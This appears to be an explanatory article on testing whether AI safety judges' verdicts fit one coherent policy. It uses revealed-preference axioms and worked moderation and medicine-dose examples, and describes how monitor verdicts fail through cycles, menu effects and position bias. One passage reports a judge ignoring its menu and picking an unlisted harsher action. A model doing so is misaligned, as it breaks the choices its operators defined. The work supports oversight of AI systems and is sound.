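# Testing whether an AI judge's safety verdicts follow one coherent policy

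## What a safety judge is, and what it means for its verdicts to follow one policy

A safety judge is an AI model that reads what another AI model produced and returns a verdict on its safety. The material may be a single chatbot reply or the whole record of an AI agent's work on a task, including the pages it opened, the commands it ran, and the messages it sent. Most judges also receive a written policy, meaning the rules or rubric a developer puts into the prompt. Developers rely on these judges because people cannot read everything deployed models write.

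A single judge may return thousands of verdicts in a day, and an auditor can test whether one policy could have produced them all. This is separate from testing whether the verdicts are correct. Economists have studied a similar question since 1938, whether all of a shopper's purchases could come from one set of preferences. Their methods need only the choices themselves, not a list of correct answers, and can be adapted to judges.

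### Where the verdicts go

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two models that are typical judges. Each takes a written policy and a piece of content, and returns a conclusion and its reasoning. Because the policy is in the prompt, a developer can rewrite it without retraining the model. OpenAI based the design on Safety Reasoner, an internal tool that checks images and videos step by step while other models generate them, and blocks the unsafe ones. In some of the company's launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of total computing power.

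Other verdicts are used in benchmarks. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) points out that several benchmarks for AI agents use a judge's verdicts as a stand-in for the truth about whether the agent complied with a policy. People then rely on those verdicts to rank models, make deployment decisions and report on attempted attacks.

Verdicts also become training data. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of shaping a chatbot's behavior, people compare pairs of responses, a second model (the reward model) learns from the comparisons to score responses, and the chatbot is trained to earn high scores. An AI labeler replaces the people who compare responses. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes two well-known versions. Constitutional AI, from 2022, replaces human judgments of harmlessness with a short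 list of written principles, which a model uses to criticize and revise its own outputs, and the resulting comparisons train the reward model. In RLAIF, from 2023, an off-the-shelf language model labels the pairs directly. Rawat notes that in both cases the preferences that shape the new model no longer come from a sample of people.

Incoherent labels are especially harmful here. The reward model gives each response a single score *r*, and the standard formula for the probability that response A beats response B is σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B)), where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. These scores put all the responses in one ranking, so they cannot reproduce the labels of an AI labeler that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. If those three labels are the only data, the best fit gives A, B and C the same score. Someone inspecting the finished reward model would not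 see that the labeler had contradicted itself.

### One judge, four forms of verdict

For example, a judge might review a chatbot's answers about medicine doses. Under its written policy, the judge must mark an answer unsafe if it could lead someone to take or give a harmful dose, considering who is asking and what the answer warns about. A dose above the limit on the medicine's label and a user under 18 both count toward a verdict of unsafe, while a warning in the answer and a user who is a nurse count toward safe. These four yes-or-no facts give sixteen combinations, but four of those describe a nurse under 18, so twelve are worth considering.

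The simplest verdict on such an answer is safe or unsafe. A judge may instead return a score, or a severity grade that someone later turns into a score. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) uses both, with grades from "pass" to "critical" and results on a scale of 0 to 100. A judge may also pick the better of two responses to the same question, which is what an AI labeler usually does. *FairJudge* (2026) treats judging one answer and judging a pair as separate tasks with separate inputs. Finally, a judge may choose an action from a list, such as publishing the answer, adding a warning, blocking it or sending it to a pharmacist. OpenAI uses Safety Reasoner in a similar way, to sort outputs into detailed categories that determine how the system responds.

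Scores, preferences, and safe-or-unsafe verdicts carry different information. A score becomes a safe-or-unsafe verdict once someone sets a cutoff, but a preference can't be converted this way, because a judge may prefer the less dangerous of two answers and still mark each one unsafe when it sees them separately. The choice of test therefore depends on which form the judge's verdicts take.

### Accuracy, agreement, stability and coherence

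Most published figures on judges measure accuracy, or how well the verdicts match trusted labels. OpenAI's *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* reports an F1 score of 82.9% for the larger of its two models on a set of moderation examples from 2022. F1 combines the share of flagged items that deserved a flag with the share of items deserving a flag that got one. An auditor would measure the medicine judge's accuracy by having pharmacists label a few hundred answers and comparing its verdicts with their labels.

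An auditor can measure agreement between judges without an expert to decide which verdict is right, by giving two judges the same answer and checking whether their verdicts match. Weng and colleagues did this with records of agents' actions and found that pairs of judges agreed on 63% to 88% of cases. Raw percentages like these can overstate how well judges agree, because two judges that call nearly everything safe will agree most of the time whatever they are reading. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic that equals 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance. When six judges assessed chatbot answers in areas such as financial advice and automated hiring decisions, 74% to 79% of their safety verdicts matched, depending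 on the language, but alpha was slightly below zero in all six languages. On violence and other overt harms, alpha ranged from 0.42 to 0.61.

A judge is stable on reruns if it gives the same verdict each time it sees the same case. Weng and colleagues ran each prompt three times at temperature zero, the setting at which a model should always pick its most likely next word, and counted how often two runs gave different verdicts. The rate was 0.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 6.8% for GPT-5.4-mini. It was 6.3% for GPT-5.6-sol, a much larger model than GPT-5.4-mini, so scale did not obviously help.

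Coherence is about whether one judge's verdicts on different cases fit together. Suppose the medicine judge marks an answer with an excessive dose unsafe when an adult asks, but safe when a 15-year-old asks, with everything else the same. The judge may give the same two verdicts in a hundred reruns, and another judge may agree with both. The verdicts are still incoherent if being under 18 is supposed to count toward unsafe. This inconsistency can be found without knowing the correct verdict in either case, and if such pairs are rare, they will barely lower the judge's accuracy.

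A judge can do well on one of the four properties and badly on another. In experiments by Weng and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash changed its verdict on only 1.1% of reruns but agreed with GPT-5.4-mini on just 63% of cases. GPT-4o-mini, one of the judges Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested, gave every answer in the regulated-advice group the same safety label in all six languages, which is perfectly consistent but could also be achieved by a program that ignores its input.

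A judge can disagree with other judges and still follow a coherent policy. In the same study, Claude Haiku 4.5 differed from the others by marking most of the regulated advice unsafe, on the ground that a language model should not give such advice at all. That is a recognizable policy, but how steadily Haiku followed it is harder to tell. Across translations, it had the lowest raw consistency of the six judges (80%) but the highest alpha (0.58) of the five for which alpha can be computed. The two measures rank it so differently because the other judges used one label almost every time.

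Some published "agreement" figures don't cleanly measure any of these things. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) used one small Llama model as three "judges" by giving it three versions of a judging prompt. The three labels were unanimous on 75.1% of about 2.5 million outputs, a figure the paper distinguishes from agreement with human annotators.

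### Revealed preference and rationalizability

Economists cannot observe a shopper's preferences directly, but they can observe what the shopper buys. If someone buys tea when coffee was available at the same price, economists infer that the person preferred tea, at least on that occasion. A ranking inferred this way is called a revealed preference. Rawat traces this work from Paul Samuelson, who proposed the first consistency condition for such choices in 1938, through Hendrik Houthakker, who extended it from single pairs of choices to chains of them in 1950, to Sydney Afriat and Hal Varian, who turned the theory into tests for a finite list of purchases.

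Economists call choices rationalizable when some ranking of the options would lead a person to make all of them. In the usual definition, given in lecture notes from Columbia University, a utility function *u*, which assigns a number to every option, rationalizes a set of choices if the options chosen from each menu are always the ones with the highest *u* on that menu. The function only has to fit the choices, and need not describe anything that went on in the chooser's mind.

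A judge's counterpart to the utility function is an underlying policy, meaning a rule, ranking or trade-off that would produce all the observed verdicts. This policy may differ from the one written in the prompt. For example, the medicine judge may have no instructions about answer length, yet its verdicts may fit a rule that counts long answers as safer. Those verdicts would be coherent even though nobody intended the policy they follow.

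Researchers have so far applied these tests mostly to behavior other than safety judging. Rawat surveys revealed-preference work on language models, covering budget allocation, consumer choices, moral choices and belief updating, and finds that models are consistent in some narrow domains and fragile in others. Because the results shift with the prompt, the model version and the domain, Rawat recommends treating them as diagnostics of a particular trained system, not as proof that a model has a stable utility function. The same caution applies to results from tests of safety judges.

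### Why a lookup table defeats an unrestricted test

If the medicine judge reviews 500 different answers once each, a single policy can always match all 500 verdicts, even if the judge flipped a coin for every answer. If the cases are *x*₁ to *x*₅₀₀ and the verdicts are *v*₁ to *v*₅₀₀, one such policy is the table that assigns *v*₁ to *x*₁, *v*₂ to *x*₂, and so on.

Judging some cases twice changes little. If a judge calls the same answer "safe" on one run and "unsafe" on another, its verdicts cannot all match a table with one entry per case. But such a reversal only shows that the judge is unstable, which an auditor can measure directly.

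The point holds for choices in general. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* credits the AI researcher Rohin Shah with a version of it, that any history of behavior is consistent with coherence because the agent might have a utility function that rates that history above every alternative. Philosophers meet the same problem when they try to defend someone whose preferences seem circular. Suppose the judge prefers answer A to B, B to C, and C to A. A defender can reply that "C when compared with A" and "C when compared with B" are two different things, which removes the circle. Filipović's *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* examines this strategy and John Broome's objection that it can make the consistency requirements vacuous. If any difference between situations is enough to treat options as distinct, no pattern of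 preferences violates those requirements.

Any two real cases differ in some way. Two answers about the same dose will differ in wording, or in the user's name and the time of day. So we can test whether a judge is coherent only after stating a hypothesis about which differences may affect its verdicts, and how.

### Four restrictions that give a test content

An auditor can first check whether irrelevant differences change the judge's verdicts. For the medicine judge, the hypothesis might be that only the four listed facts matter, so two answers alike in all four must get the same verdict whatever the user's name or the language of the conversation. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found a violation of this sort in a general safety judge. Gemini 2.5 Flash marked the Hindi translation of an answer unsafe because it lacked warnings, but marked the English original safe although it lacked them too.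 Machine translation may have changed other things about the answer, but not whether it contained warnings. Weng and colleagues apply the same requirement to the written policy, so rewording the rules without changing their meaning should not change the verdict.

Relevant differences should change the verdict only in a known direction. If the judge marks an answer unsafe for an adult, it should not mark the same answer safe for a child. If it accepts an answer that has no warning, adding a warning should not make the answer unsafe. Weng and colleagues again apply the same idea to changes in the rules, where moving from a strict policy to a lenient one should turn unsafe verdicts into safe ones and almost never the reverse.

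The first restriction, that only the four facts matter, reduces the 500 answers to twelve kinds of case. With two possible verdicts for each kind, there are 2¹² = 4,096 patterns, and a lookup table can reproduce any of them. The second restriction is that an answer never becomes safer when the dose rises, when the warning is missing, or when the user changes from nurse to ordinary adult or from ordinary adult to minor. Only 50 of the 4,096 patterns satisfy it. Those 50 include "always safe" and "always unsafe," so the restriction does not guarantee a useful judge. It also leaves open whether a warning makes up for an excessive dose, which reasonable policies can differ on.

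When the verdict is a preference or an action, following one policy requires the judge's choices to fit a single ranking, whatever options are on the menu. Suppose the judge can either publish an answer as it stands or add a warning, and it adds the warning. The auditor then adds "block" to the menu, and the judge publishes the answer as it stands. No single ranking of the three actions yields both choices, because the first requires the warning to rank above plain publication and the second requires the reverse.

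The remaining restriction is that a consistent policy would weigh a judge's two possible errors, missing a harmful answer and raising a false alarm over a harmless one, in the same ratio throughout. Suppose the medicine judge, when asked for probabilities, gives one answer a 20% chance of causing harm and another a 30% chance. If it marks the first unsafe and the second safe, no single ratio accounts for both verdicts. Marking the first unsafe makes sense only if a missed harm is at least four times as bad as a false alarm, while marking the second safe makes sense only if it is at most about two and a third times as bad.

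All four are hypotheses about what the judge ought to treat as relevant, and the auditor can get them wrong. A hospital might have good reason to hold answers for nurses to a stricter standard, since a nurse can act on them immediately, and the expected direction would then reverse. *FairJudge* makes the related point that the same answer may deserve different and equally logical judgments under different rules. The auditor would naturally take the restrictions from the written policy, and should fix them before looking at the verdicts, because an auditor who chooses afterward which differences matter can make any judge look coherent and almost any judge look incoherent.

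### What a representation theorem adds

Suppose the auditor's hypothesis is that one ranking lies behind all the judge's preferences. One way to test this is to search for direct reversals, where the judge prefers A to B on one occasion and B to A on another. A judge that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A passes this check, yet no ranking fits its preferences. The absence of reversals is therefore necessary for a single ranking but not sufficient. The auditor still needs a way to tell whether a judge that passes a given set of checks could fail another.

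A representation theorem answers this. Under such a theorem, choices satisfy certain conditions, called axioms, if and only if some objective of a given kind could have produced them. Anyone with a consistent objective of that kind therefore obeys the axioms. The converse matters more to the auditor, because it guarantees that a fitting objective exists whenever the observed choices obey the axioms. *Revealed Rationality* (2026), by the economist Isaiah Andrews, builds on this converse. Because the axioms are both necessary and sufficient, a model that passes "cannot be rejected on rationality grounds" by any other test of the same data. A benchmark that checks only a few properties of rational choice does not guarantee this.

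The simplest of Andrews's three cases applies to a judge whose scores are meant as probabilities of harm. Suppose the medicine judge puts the chance that a user will come to harm at 30% and, when asked separately, puts the chance that the same user will come to no harm at 50%. At those odds, someone could buy a bet on each outcome for a total of 80 cents and collect a dollar whatever happened. Bruno de Finetti proved in the 1930s that a set of stated probabilities allows a guaranteed loss of this kind if and only if no probability distribution fits it. Andrews uses the size of the loss as a score, defined as the largest profit a bettor can guarantee per dollar of total stakes, where a bet's stake is the amount it pays if it wins. Here the profit is 20 cents on two one-dollar stakes, so the score is 10 cents. A coherent judge would score zero. Calculating the score doesn't require knowing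 whether anyone was harmed.

Andrews's second case is Afriat's theorem, which does the same for choices from budgets through a condition called GARP. The third, from Federico Echenique and Kota Saito, shows when one set of beliefs and one utility function together explain choices among uncertain payoffs. Andrews found no application of this test to data from language models.

The guarantee covers only one hypothesis and the verdicts already collected, so a judge that has been consistent so far may be inconsistent on the next case. It also doesn't mean that the objective that fits the verdicts is a good one. Andrews states explicitly that a perfectly coherent model can have terrible aims.

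Andrews also recommends giving the model one fixed role for each batch of questions and testing consistency within that role, which matters a good deal for judges. The axioms concern a single decision-maker, and it is not clear that a model should give the same answers as a weather forecaster as it does in another role. Andrews cites a 2025 study by Wen in which personas such as "biotechnology expert" and "economist" substantially reduced models' compliance with GARP.

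For the medicine judge, the fixed role could be reviewer for a pharmacy's public website. A reviewer for a hospital's internal system may properly accept answers that the website's reviewer should block, so an auditor who pooled their verdicts would find contradictions that neither reviewer's verdicts contain on their own. That the user is a nurse is a fact about the case rather than the role, and a reviewer in one role has to weigh it the same way every time.

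## Testing preferences between responses and choices from menus

When a judge picks the better of two responses, or one action from a list, the auditor can test whether all its picks fit a single ranking. The calculation takes only a few lines of code, but the auditor has to decide which picks to test together and how to treat pairs on which the judge's choice varies. Researchers have made these decisions differently, which helps explain why their results are so far apart.

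### From picks to a graph

Suppose a moderation judge reads a post in which a user mocks a named coworker. The judge can approve the post, add a warning, hide it, remove it, or suspend the user. The auditor shows the judge this post several times, each time offering only some of the five actions. After each choice, the auditor draws an arrow from the chosen action to each other action on offer.

| Menu | Pick | Arrows |
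|---|---|---|
| warn, hide | hide | hide → warn |
| approve, warn | warn | warn → approve |
| approve, hide | approve | approve → hide |
| remove, suspend | remove | remove → suspend |
| approve, remove, suspend | suspend | suspend → approve, suspend → remove |

If one ranking produced every pick, all the arrows run down that ranking, and following them never leads back to the starting action. To check this, the auditor finds an action that no arrow points to, adds it to the end of a list, deletes it along with its arrows, and repeats. If every action ends up on the list, the list is a ranking that explains all the picks. If at some stage every remaining action has an arrow pointing to it, as happens at the first step in the example, those actions contain a cycle.

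This judge contradicts itself in two ways. First, it prefers "hide" to "warn", "warn" to "approve", and "approve" to "hide". This violates transitivity, which requires that a judge preferring A to B and B to C also prefer A to C. Second, it picks "remove" over "suspend", but picks "suspend" when "approve" is added to the menu. This violates the weak axiom of revealed preference, under which a judge that picks A when B is available never picks B when A is available. The strong axiom (SARP) rules out both contradictions because it forbids cycles of any length. The weak axiom alone would not rule out the cycle through "hide", "warn" and "approve", which contains no direct reversal.

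The switch from remove to suspend also violates independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), which requires that adding an option never reverse the choice between two others. If the judge had picked approve from the larger menu, it would not have violated IIA, because that choice would not show how remove compares with suspend.

These conditions overlap. Once the auditor has asked about all ten pairs of actions, every violation of the weak axiom also shows up as an IIA reversal. If the judge picks A from one menu and B from another, and both menus offered both actions, its choice between A and B alone must contradict one of those picks. Pairs alone can reveal loops but not menu effects, so adding menus of three is worth the extra calls. A loop among three actions will then also show up as a reversal, because whichever action the judge picks from the three loses to one of the others in a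 pair.

Each graph should include only choices about one post, or about responses to one prompt, because a judge that removes a threat and approves a joke has not contradicted itself. The menu can also give the judge information. If it includes "suspend", the judge might reasonably infer that the platform takes the post seriously and become stricter as a result. One remedy is to tell the judge every time that all five actions exist but only some are available now.

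### How large a failure is

SARP gives only a pass or a fail, and one odd pick among hundreds is enough to fail. The Houtman-Maks index measures how consistent the picks are, as the largest share that the auditor can keep without a contradiction. In the table, the auditor must drop one of the three picks that form the loop and one of the two picks about remove and suspend. That leaves three of the five picks, so the index is 60%.

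With five actions there are 120 possible rankings, so a program can try each one and count how many picks it explains. The index is the highest count divided by the number of picks. Longer lists of options need a more efficient search because the number of rankings grows quickly. The picks that the best ranking doesn't explain give the auditor a short list to read by hand, but they aren't always the mistakes. If three picks form a loop, dropping any one of them resolves it equally well.

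For judges that compare responses in pairs, researchers usually report the share of triples that form a cycle. The statisticians Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith found a way to count these triples without drawing the graph. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) notes that classical diagnostics of this kind need no model of how the choices arose. In a triple without a cycle, exactly one response beats the other two. So if response *i* wins *w*ᵢ comparisons, the number of triples without a cycle is the sum of *w*ᵢ(*w*ᵢ − 1)/2 over all responses, and the rest are cyclic. For example, if five responses have 3, 3, 3, 1 and 0 wins, then 3 + 3 + 3 + 0 + 0 = 9 of the ten triples have no cycle, and the remaining one is cyclic.

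### How often judges go in circles

The evidence on pairs comes from judges of general writing quality, not safety. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) used AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a judge compares two models' answers to the same instruction. For trios of models, they had the judge compare each pair of answers in both orders and averaged the results. With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, 3.98% of instructions produced non-transitive preferences when the three models were far apart in quality, and 8.45% did when all three were close. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate was 21% to 23% regardless of the quality gap, not much better than the 25% expected from coin tosses.

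Much of this came from position bias, a tendency to favor whichever answer comes first (or second) in the prompt. For more than 96% of instructions, swapping the answers changed at least one of GPT-3.5-Turbo's three preferences. GPT-4-Turbo was much steadier, but it still produced some cycles on instructions where swapping the answers changed none of its preferences.

AlpacaEval ranks models by how often they beat one fixed baseline model, and the cycles made those rankings depend on which baseline was used. When Xu and colleagues used each of 20 models as the baseline in turn, only 20% of the models kept the same rank throughout.

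Both of those judges are now several generations old. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) tested six newer ones, including GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano, on 200 school texts (compared for readability) and 200 student essays. Every judge had a strict-cycle rate of 0.0% on both sets.

That result follows partly from how Brocai and Becker define a tie. They ask about each pair in both orders and count it as a tie if the verdict flips, so a judge whose verdicts often flip has few chances to complete a cycle. Gemma-3-4B kept its verdict on only 22% of pairs of school texts, and its cycle rate was also 0.0%. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) handles this problem by counting only triples in which the judge names the same winner in both orders for all three pairs. At most 1.7% of those triples were cyclic, and four of the eight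 combinations of judge and prompt layout had no cycles at all. An auditor who uses this method should also report how many triples were left, since a low cycle rate among only a few triples is weak evidence about the judge as a whole.

*LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) found higher rates among judges of long answers to questions, with violations in 4.7% of triples for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. However, it excludes as untestable some triples in which one answer beats both of the others. Those triples cannot contain a cycle, so excluding them probably raises the rates.

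### Whether near-ties excuse a cycle

Brocai and Becker found many triples that break transitivity once ties count. In the most common kind, the judge ties A with B and B with C, yet prefers A to C. This happened in 4% to 29% of triples, depending on the judge and the texts. It is expected if the judge can only detect differences above a certain size, because two undetectable differences can add up to a detectable one. A strict ranking with ties rules out this pattern, but a sensible policy with a margin for indifference can produce it. The auditor should decide in advance which of the two to test for.

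They also argue that inconsistency between close alternatives is a poor guide to a judge's quality. Under the formula that reward models use, flipping one verdict changes the log-likelihood by exactly the gap |*r*(A) − *r*(B)| between the two responses' scores. A flip is therefore strong evidence of error when the scores are far apart, but it barely changes the log-likelihood when they are close. Across twelve combinations of judge and text collection, consistency on pairs with widely separated scores correlated at 0.90 with how well the judge recovered the human ranking. The rate of intransitivity correlated at −0.61, which is not statistically significant with so few points.

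That is a good reason to report cycles separately for close and distant responses, but a weaker reason to ignore cycles among close responses in safety work. Brocai and Becker want to recover a ranking of many texts, where small errors average out. An AI labeler often compares two responses that one model gave to the same prompt, so many of its pairs may be close. If it consistently favors longer answers in those pairs, for example, that bias could carry over into training. Whether to drop cyclic labels before training depends on what caused them.

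Near-ties do not explain every cycle. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked seven open-weight models to compare items on four tasks, one of them a set of dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. If the athlete and the old woman were near-equals, that last preference should have been weak. This evidence concerns moral choices and rests on repeated sampling, which needs its own statistical tests.

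### What averages conceal

A judge can have a low overall rate of cyclic preferences and still be seriously inconsistent on particular cases. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, had four judges compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents, which gives 56 triples per document. When the judges compared the summaries for coherence, 0.8% to 4.1% of triples were cyclic overall. But between a third and a half of the documents had at least one cycle, and for one document, 17 of Mistral Small's 56 triples (30.4%) were cyclic, out of a possible maximum of 20.

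Averaging the choices before running the test is worse, because it can create an ordering that no individual case supports. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) gave five models pairs of short stories, each story violating a different moral principle, and asked which was morally worse. They used stories at six levels of severity and presented every pair in both orders, which gave twelve sets of choices per model. They took the more probable answer as the model's choice, and 36 of the 60 sets fitted a single ranking. GPT-5.2 had the most, with ten of its twelve.

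After the researchers averaged each model's probabilities over all twelve sets, four of the five models each fitted a single ranking, and the four rankings were nearly identical. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from the model's individual sets. Some variation between levels of severity may be legitimate. But reversing the order of the two stories should change nothing, and it changed the ranking or its violations in 26 of 30 comparisons.

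This is survey evidence about moral values, and Wasson and colleagues read each choice from the probabilities of the first word-piece the model would write, before any reasoning. The danger of averaging still applies to safety judges. Combining a moderation judge's picks over 500 posts might show that it usually prefers "remove" to "hide" and "hide" to "warn", but it would not show whether its picks about any single post were consistent.

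### Scores that cannot form a cycle

If a judge gives each response a separate score and the higher score wins, its preferences cannot form cycles, as with a reward model's scores. This method guarantees that the judge passes a transitivity test, so passing is not evidence of coherence.

A judge asked for a score from 1 to 9 gives each number some probability. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) used this whole distribution instead of the single most likely score. Comparing average scores can never produce a cycle, but comparing which distribution would more often yield the higher score can, just as three dice can be numbered so that each tends to beat the next in a circle. Even so, on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations, the second method was intransitive in at most 0.6% of triples.

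Direct comparison did worse, and its results depended heavily on the details of the method. Llama-3.1-8B was intransitive in 23.4% of triples when it wrote out its reasoning and the researchers combined its final picks from the two orders, counting a disagreement as a tie. When they averaged its probabilities over the two orders before choosing a winner, the rate fell to 4.0%. For GPT-4o, the rates were 2.6% and 0.7%. An auditor should therefore test the method actually in use, because a low rate from averaged probabilities is weak evidence about a product that reads only the judge's final answer.

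Written reasoning raised these rates slightly in all four comparisons. Without it, Llama's rates were 21.8% and 2.3%, and GPT-4o's were 2.2% and 0.3%. Xu and colleagues also found more non-transitive preferences when the judge reasoned in writing, even though its position bias fell. Wang and colleagues suggest that a judge may commit to one line of argument and lose the uncertainty in its initial probabilities.

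This may not hold for current reasoning models. Andrews cites a 2026 study by Tak and colleagues in which models that used more tokens for reasoning satisfied the standard axioms of rational choice substantially more often. An auditor can find out whether reasoning has this effect on a particular judge by running the same triples with reasoning on and off.

### What happens when the menu grows

The closest published test to the moderation example is PrefGraph's *Detecting Inconsistency in AI Agents*, a benchmark in the documentation of a software package. It covers five workplace tasks, including content moderation, where the actions are approve, warning, hide, remove with a strike, and suspend with a legal referral. Each task has ten short cases and five versions of the prompt, making 50 combinations. For each combination, GPT-4o-mini, at temperature zero, chose one action from each of the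 ten possible pairs and from each of five three-action menus.

The documentation's prose sometimes contradicts its tables. According to the prose, only the decision-tree prompt (a set of if-then rules) reached a 100% pass rate on any task, but the table also shows 100% for the conservative prompt on customer support. The figures here come from the tables.

| Task | SARP passes | IIA reversals |
|---|---|---|
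| Alert triage | 92% | 2 |
| Customer support | 88% | 3 |
| Procurement | 84% | 8 |
| Content moderation | 82% | 9 |
| Job screening | 74% | 15 |

In moderation, 41 of the 50 combinations passed (82%). Of the nine reversals, four occurred under the conservative prompt, three under the decision-tree prompt, and two under a prompt that favored automation. Detailed rules did not reliably help. The decision-tree prompt produced a perfect score on procurement but the most reversals of any prompt on job screening.

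Moderation passed on 60% of the cases labeled clear and on all of those labeled ambiguous or adversarial. An auditor who tested only borderline posts, expecting trouble there, would have missed every failure.

Many of the reversals followed a pattern that the documentation calls a severity anchor. The judge picked remove over suspend when those were the only choices, but picked suspend when approve was also available. Adding suspend could also move the choice from approve to remove. If a team adds a harsher penalty to its list, the judge could therefore start removing posts that it used to approve, even if it never picks the new penalty.

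Newer work on other tasks also finds that the menu of options affects a model's choices. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) reports a pre-registered test of a commercial model called Jev. When Jev sorted bank customers' questions, adding one option changed its top choice for 5% to 6% of questions, or 15% when the new option was a near-copy of an existing one. On contested questions, the rates were 14% to 16%, or 31% for near-copies. In some of these cases, Jev may have picked the new option itself, which would not be a reversal. Overall accuracy was 85.5% before the additions and 85.3% to 86.1% after, so an accuracy check would not have revealed the problem.

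That study also tested a stricter version of IIA, in which a new option must leave the odds between two existing options unchanged. Every added option changed the odds. An option that resembled the wrong answer tended to take probability from it, which shifted the odds toward the right answer. *Rigel-Ladon* (2026), which repeats the test on an open model, reports that the original used 299,463 calls and that the shift grew with the number of options. If a moderation judge behaves the same way, splitting "hide" into "hide for a day" and "hide for a week" could divide the support for hiding and leave "remove" as the top choice.

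Rankings seem more consistent than this suggests. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had twelve models choose among investments with different average returns and risks. The models' choices were perfectly or almost perfectly transitive, but they did worst on IIA and on ignoring an option's position on the menu. Adding a plainly inferior investment often changed how strongly a model preferred one of the original two, but it changed the choice only when the two were nearly equal. If a safety judge behaved the same way, most menu effects would occur on posts where two actions are almost equally appropriate. PrefGraph's failures on clear cases suggest otherwise, though they come from one older model, which also wrote the cases.

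PrefGraph also never offered more than three actions at once, whereas a deployed judge would normally see all five. An audit should include the full menu, since the judge's verdicts on that menu are the ones that take effect.

### When the judge refuses every option

On some severe posts, when the menu offered only mild actions, GPT-4o-mini answered with a harsher action that was not on the menu. PrefGraph counts this as a SARP violation but suggests reading it as a safety floor, a level of severity below which the model will not go.

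The suggestion is plausible. If a written policy requires the removal of threats, a judge that must either approve a threat or attach a warning has no acceptable option. Its refusal does not contradict any of its other picks, but it does violate SARP's assumption that the judge always chooses something from the menu. Buchanan and Foster distinguish refusals from inconsistent rankings by separately scoring how much probability a model puts on the options offered.

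But an auditor who attributes every refusal to a floor can also make any judge look coherent. To avoid this, the auditor can test whether the floor is fixed. Suppose the floor for a post is remove. The judge should then refuse all four menus containing only approve, warn and hide (three pairs and one menu of three), and pick remove or suspend from every other menu. If it refuses to choose between approve and warn but picks warn when hide is also available, no fixed floor explains its behavior. The floor should also never become more lenient as the post gets worse.

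A better design adds "none of these" to every menu. Refusal then becomes an ordinary choice, so SARP applies without special treatment. For example, a judge whose lowest acceptable action is remove will rank "none of these" below remove and above hide. However, a cautious judge may choose "none of these" so often that its choices reveal little about how it ranks the other actions, so the auditor may want to run the menus both with and without the option.

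The published tables do not show how many moderation failures were refusals. Three of the nine failing combinations came from the two prompts that had no IIA reversals, so each must involve a longer cycle or a refusal. If all three were refusals, and the auditor accepted them as a floor, the pass rate would rise from 82% to 88%. Even a justified refusal can be a problem in deployment, because software that expects one of the listed actions may be unable to handle any other.

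### Trade-offs under a budget

Some decisions are matters of degree, such as how a judge divides 100 minutes of human review between chatbot answers about medicine doses and answers about self-harm. By varying how long each kind of review takes, an auditor can learn how much of one kind the judge will give up for the other, which menus of separate actions cannot show.

On Monday, a dose review takes two minutes and a self-harm review takes one. The judge chooses 40 dose reviews and 20 self-harm reviews, which uses all 100 available minutes. On Tuesday the times are reversed, and the judge chooses 20 dose reviews and 40 self-harm reviews, again using all 100 minutes. Tuesday's bundle would have taken only 80 minutes on Monday (20 × 2 + 40 × 1), leaving 20 minutes for further reviews, so Monday's choice reveals a strict preference for Monday's bundle. Monday's bundle would also have taken 80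 minutes on Tuesday, so Tuesday's choice reveals the opposite preference.

This violates the generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP. Under GARP, if a chain of choices reveals bundle X to be at least as good as bundle Y, the judge never chooses Y when X would have cost less than the full budget. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) describes a GARP violation as a loop of revealed preferences with at least one strict link. The loop here has only two bundles, so it also violates the weak axiom. Unlike SARP, GARP allows the judge to be indifferent between bundles.

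Afriat's theorem explains why GARP is the right condition. A finite set of budget choices satisfies GARP if and only if some continuous, increasing and concave utility function makes every chosen bundle the best one affordable. (Concave means, roughly, that extra reviews add less and less value.) The theorem also gives a direct calculation. Each choice *t* gets a utility number *u*ₜ and a positive number λₜ, the value of an extra minute. For every pair of choices *s* and *t*, these must satisfy

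*u*ₛ − *u*ₜ ≤ λₜ × (cost of bundle *s* at prices *t* − cost of bundle *t* at prices *t*).

For Monday and Tuesday, this requires *u*₂ − *u*₁ ≤ −20λ₁ and *u*₁ − *u*₂ ≤ −20λ₂. Adding these inequalities gives 0 ≤ −20(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible when both λs are positive. No utility function that increases with more reviews can explain both choices.

The critical cost efficiency index (CCEI) measures how serious such a violation is by how far the budgets used in the comparison must shrink before the contradiction disappears. If the auditor treats a bundle as available only when it took no more than 80% of the budget, neither choice reveals a strict preference, so the CCEI is 0.8. If Tuesday's bundle had taken 95 minutes on Monday, the CCEI would have been 0.95, because weakening either revealed preference is enough to remove the contradiction. The Houtman-Maks index for the same two choices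 is 50%, because one of them must be removed to make the data consistent, and it would stay at 50% however small the waste. An auditor should report both indices, because one measures how serious the violations are and the other measures how many choices must be removed to eliminate them.

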